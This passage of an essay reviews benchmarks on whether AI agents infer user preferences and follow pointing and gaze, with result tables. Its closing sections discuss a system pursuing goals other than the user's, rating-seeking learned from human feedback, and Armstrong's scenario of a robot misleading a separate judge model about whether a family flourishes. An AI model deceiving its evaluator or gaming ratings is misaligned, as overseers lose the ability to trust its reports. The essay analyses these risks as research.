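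| | Required operations carried out | Details right that the log revealed | Details right that only the user knew | Share of necessary questions asked | Whole request right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 76% | 51% | 44% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 74% | 42% | 26% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 73% | 39% | 16% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 69% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80% | 68% | 21% | 11% | 30% |

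Claude Opus 5 got about three quarters of the inferable details right, so the very low scores in AdaptArena are probably due in large part to how the information reached the agent. The phone log described the user's actions in sentences, which suit a language model better than screenshots do. AdaptArena also scores whole tasks rather than single details.

The agents' greater weakness was seldom asking the user questions. Nearly six in ten requests left out something only the user knew, yet Claude Opus 5 contacted the user about once in every three tasks. Of the details it needed, Kimi K3 asked for only 16 percent but got 39 percent right. The two figures are averaged differently, but the gap suggests that some of its guesses were lucky. When Ning and colleagues added a separate stage for clarifying the request, agents asked more and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions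 were unnecessary.

An agent that books a table for two without asking gives the user no reason to send a signal, so failures like this don't show that agents misunderstand what people tell them. Models do seem able to learn by asking when the task is a conversation. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that they could generally uncover unstated preferences this way, though their success varied greatly by task.

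### Where the finger points

To understand pointing, a model must follow a line from a hand to an object, a skill that text can hardly teach. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take both images and words. Eight volunteers wore smart glasses in shops, flats, zoos and streets, pointed at things that interested them and asked questions such as "How do I use this?" The researchers added simulated scenes in which they could compute exactly where the finger pointed.

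| | Simulated scenes | Real photos | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 72% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 55% | 67% | 59% |
| Random answers | 31% | 29% | 30% |

In 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and an open model, the most common mistakes were choosing an object right beside the finger, or ignoring the gesture and choosing something eye-catching. In one photo, the wearer points at a white jacket, but the angle makes her finger appear closer to a brown one, and both models got it wrong. Many chimpanzees also did better when the finger was within a few centimetres of the right container.

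Telling the model that there was a gesture did not reliably help. In the simulated scenes, Gemini 3 Pro answered 51 percent of questions correctly when they included the phrase "the object I am pointing at", and 60 percent when they used "this" instead. The models seem to have trouble working out where a finger is pointing. They can probably handle the idea that people point to show each other things, since it appears so often in their training text. Tomasello's prediction describes nearly the opposite case, a creature that follows the finger but doesn't understand the gesture.

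Following someone's eyes is harder still. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, photographed a person at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects, and asked which one it was. In a later version that included GPT-5.2, the results were:

| Objects on the table | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
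| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

In some of the photos, the person kept his head still and moved only his eyes. When these photos showed more than two objects, GPT-5.2 chose the object his head was facing more often than the one he was looking at, and the direction of his eyes had no measurable effect on its answers. Neither sharper images nor an explanation of how to solve the problem helped. Zhang and colleagues think the training data is the most likely cause, because pictures that clearly show eyes looking in a different direction from the head are rare.

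Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes on VLM*, found that general-purpose models were far behind specialised programs at marking where someone was looking, but much closer to them at judging whether two people were looking at each other or at the same thing. Knowing what people usually do in such a scene may help a model somewhat with those judgements.

Practice makes models better at the geometry of pointing. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on simulated pointing alone, and its score on the real photos rose from 58 to 72 percent, level with Gemini 3 Pro. This supports the view that a machine can learn a signal in the same way it learns other behaviour, at least when someone supplies examples that pair each gesture with its target. Neither study showed the models a failed reach toward the same objects, so there is still no direct counterpart to the ape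 experiment.

### Familiar patterns and new material

A model can pass many of these tests by predicting what most people want, without using anything specific to the person. If most people who open a recipe site at six o'clock want dinner, a model that predicts dinner for all of them will often be right. Gusmão and colleagues note that in earlier tests, language models' planning performance collapsed when researchers disguised the names of the objects but kept the puzzle the same. They didn't try disguised names in their own test, so GPT-OSS-20B's good results may also depend partly on familiar words.

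Tests of gaze-following on new photos support this objection. GazeLLE, a specialised program, had performed as well as people on a standard collection of internet photos. On photos that Zhang and colleagues took themselves, it scored 78, 67 and 47 percent with two, three and four objects, well below people. In most internet photos, the direction of the head is enough to tell where someone is looking, so the earlier scores apparently overstated how well the program followed eyes.

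The objection is weaker for preferences. The phone user in iPrefBench is fictional, so no model can have read about that person's usual restaurant. A model that relied only on what most people like would not get three quarters of the details right. Still, this user's preferences were easier to infer than a real person's, because human experts revised the log wherever it gave weak or mixed evidence, until the preference was clear.

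Predicting real behaviour is a better test. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests how well models predict people's beliefs and trades from public records of their earlier decisions. Models predicted better when given a person's history, but how much better depended on whether they received it directly, as a written profile or as selected examples. The ranking of the models also changed with the task and the scoring method.

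A model can reasonably rely on familiar patterns, as people do and as Armstrong proposed. These patterns do harm when the model doesn't notice that evidence about a particular person contradicts them. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes spicy food and, according to recent messages, has just had a wisdom tooth out. Asked to order dinner, current agents typically order something spicy. The model has surely read that people with sore mouths avoid chilli, but it doesn't apply that knowledge to the order.

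### Knowing what someone wants and doing it

A system may correctly work out what a person wants and still not do it, most simply because it lacks the ability. In AdaptArena, a second model judged whether an agent's behaviour fitted the user's preference, even if the agent didn't finish the task. GPT-5-mini did best on this measure, at 30 percent, but completed only 12 percent of the tasks. Even when given the relevant preference in words, it failed 37 percent of the time. Much of the gap must therefore come from difficulty using websites, which better agents will presumably overcome.

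An agent can also be distracted from a goal it has been given. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that stating a user's values or preferences steered web agents' choices, but the agents remained highly sensitive to whatever stood out on the page. Broad values led them to explore more, while concrete preferences made them quicker and narrowed their search. If a woman asks for the cheapest honey and the agent buys the jar advertised in a large banner, repeating her instruction may not help much, because the agent already had it.

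The more serious possibility is that a system knows what someone wants, could do it, and pursues something else. Soares worried about this, and better inference does not prevent it. GPT-3 could say that Kasparov wanted to encourage his daughter, but being able to say so did not mean it would help him. How a system uses such an answer depends on how its developers trained it to act. If they rewarded it for answers that people rated highly, it may have learned to seek high ratings, which usually but not always means serving the person it is talking to.

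Armstrong saw a related danger in giving a system a goal in words. "Ensure that people flourish" becomes easier to achieve if the system can broaden what counts as flourishing. One reader replied that this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controlled the system interpreting the words. Armstrong answered that separating them would not be enough, because the system pursuing the goal could still manipulate or fool the interpreter. A household robot, for instance, might learn to describe its day in ways that led a separate language model to judge that the family was flourishing.

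High scores on AdaptArena or iPrefBench would not show that an agent had adopted the user's goal. The agents in those tests had nothing obvious to gain by ignoring the user, so an agent that was only following instructions for the moment would score just as well. To distinguish the two, a test would first have to establish that the agent could say what the user wanted and was able to do it, and then give the agent something to gain by doing otherwise.
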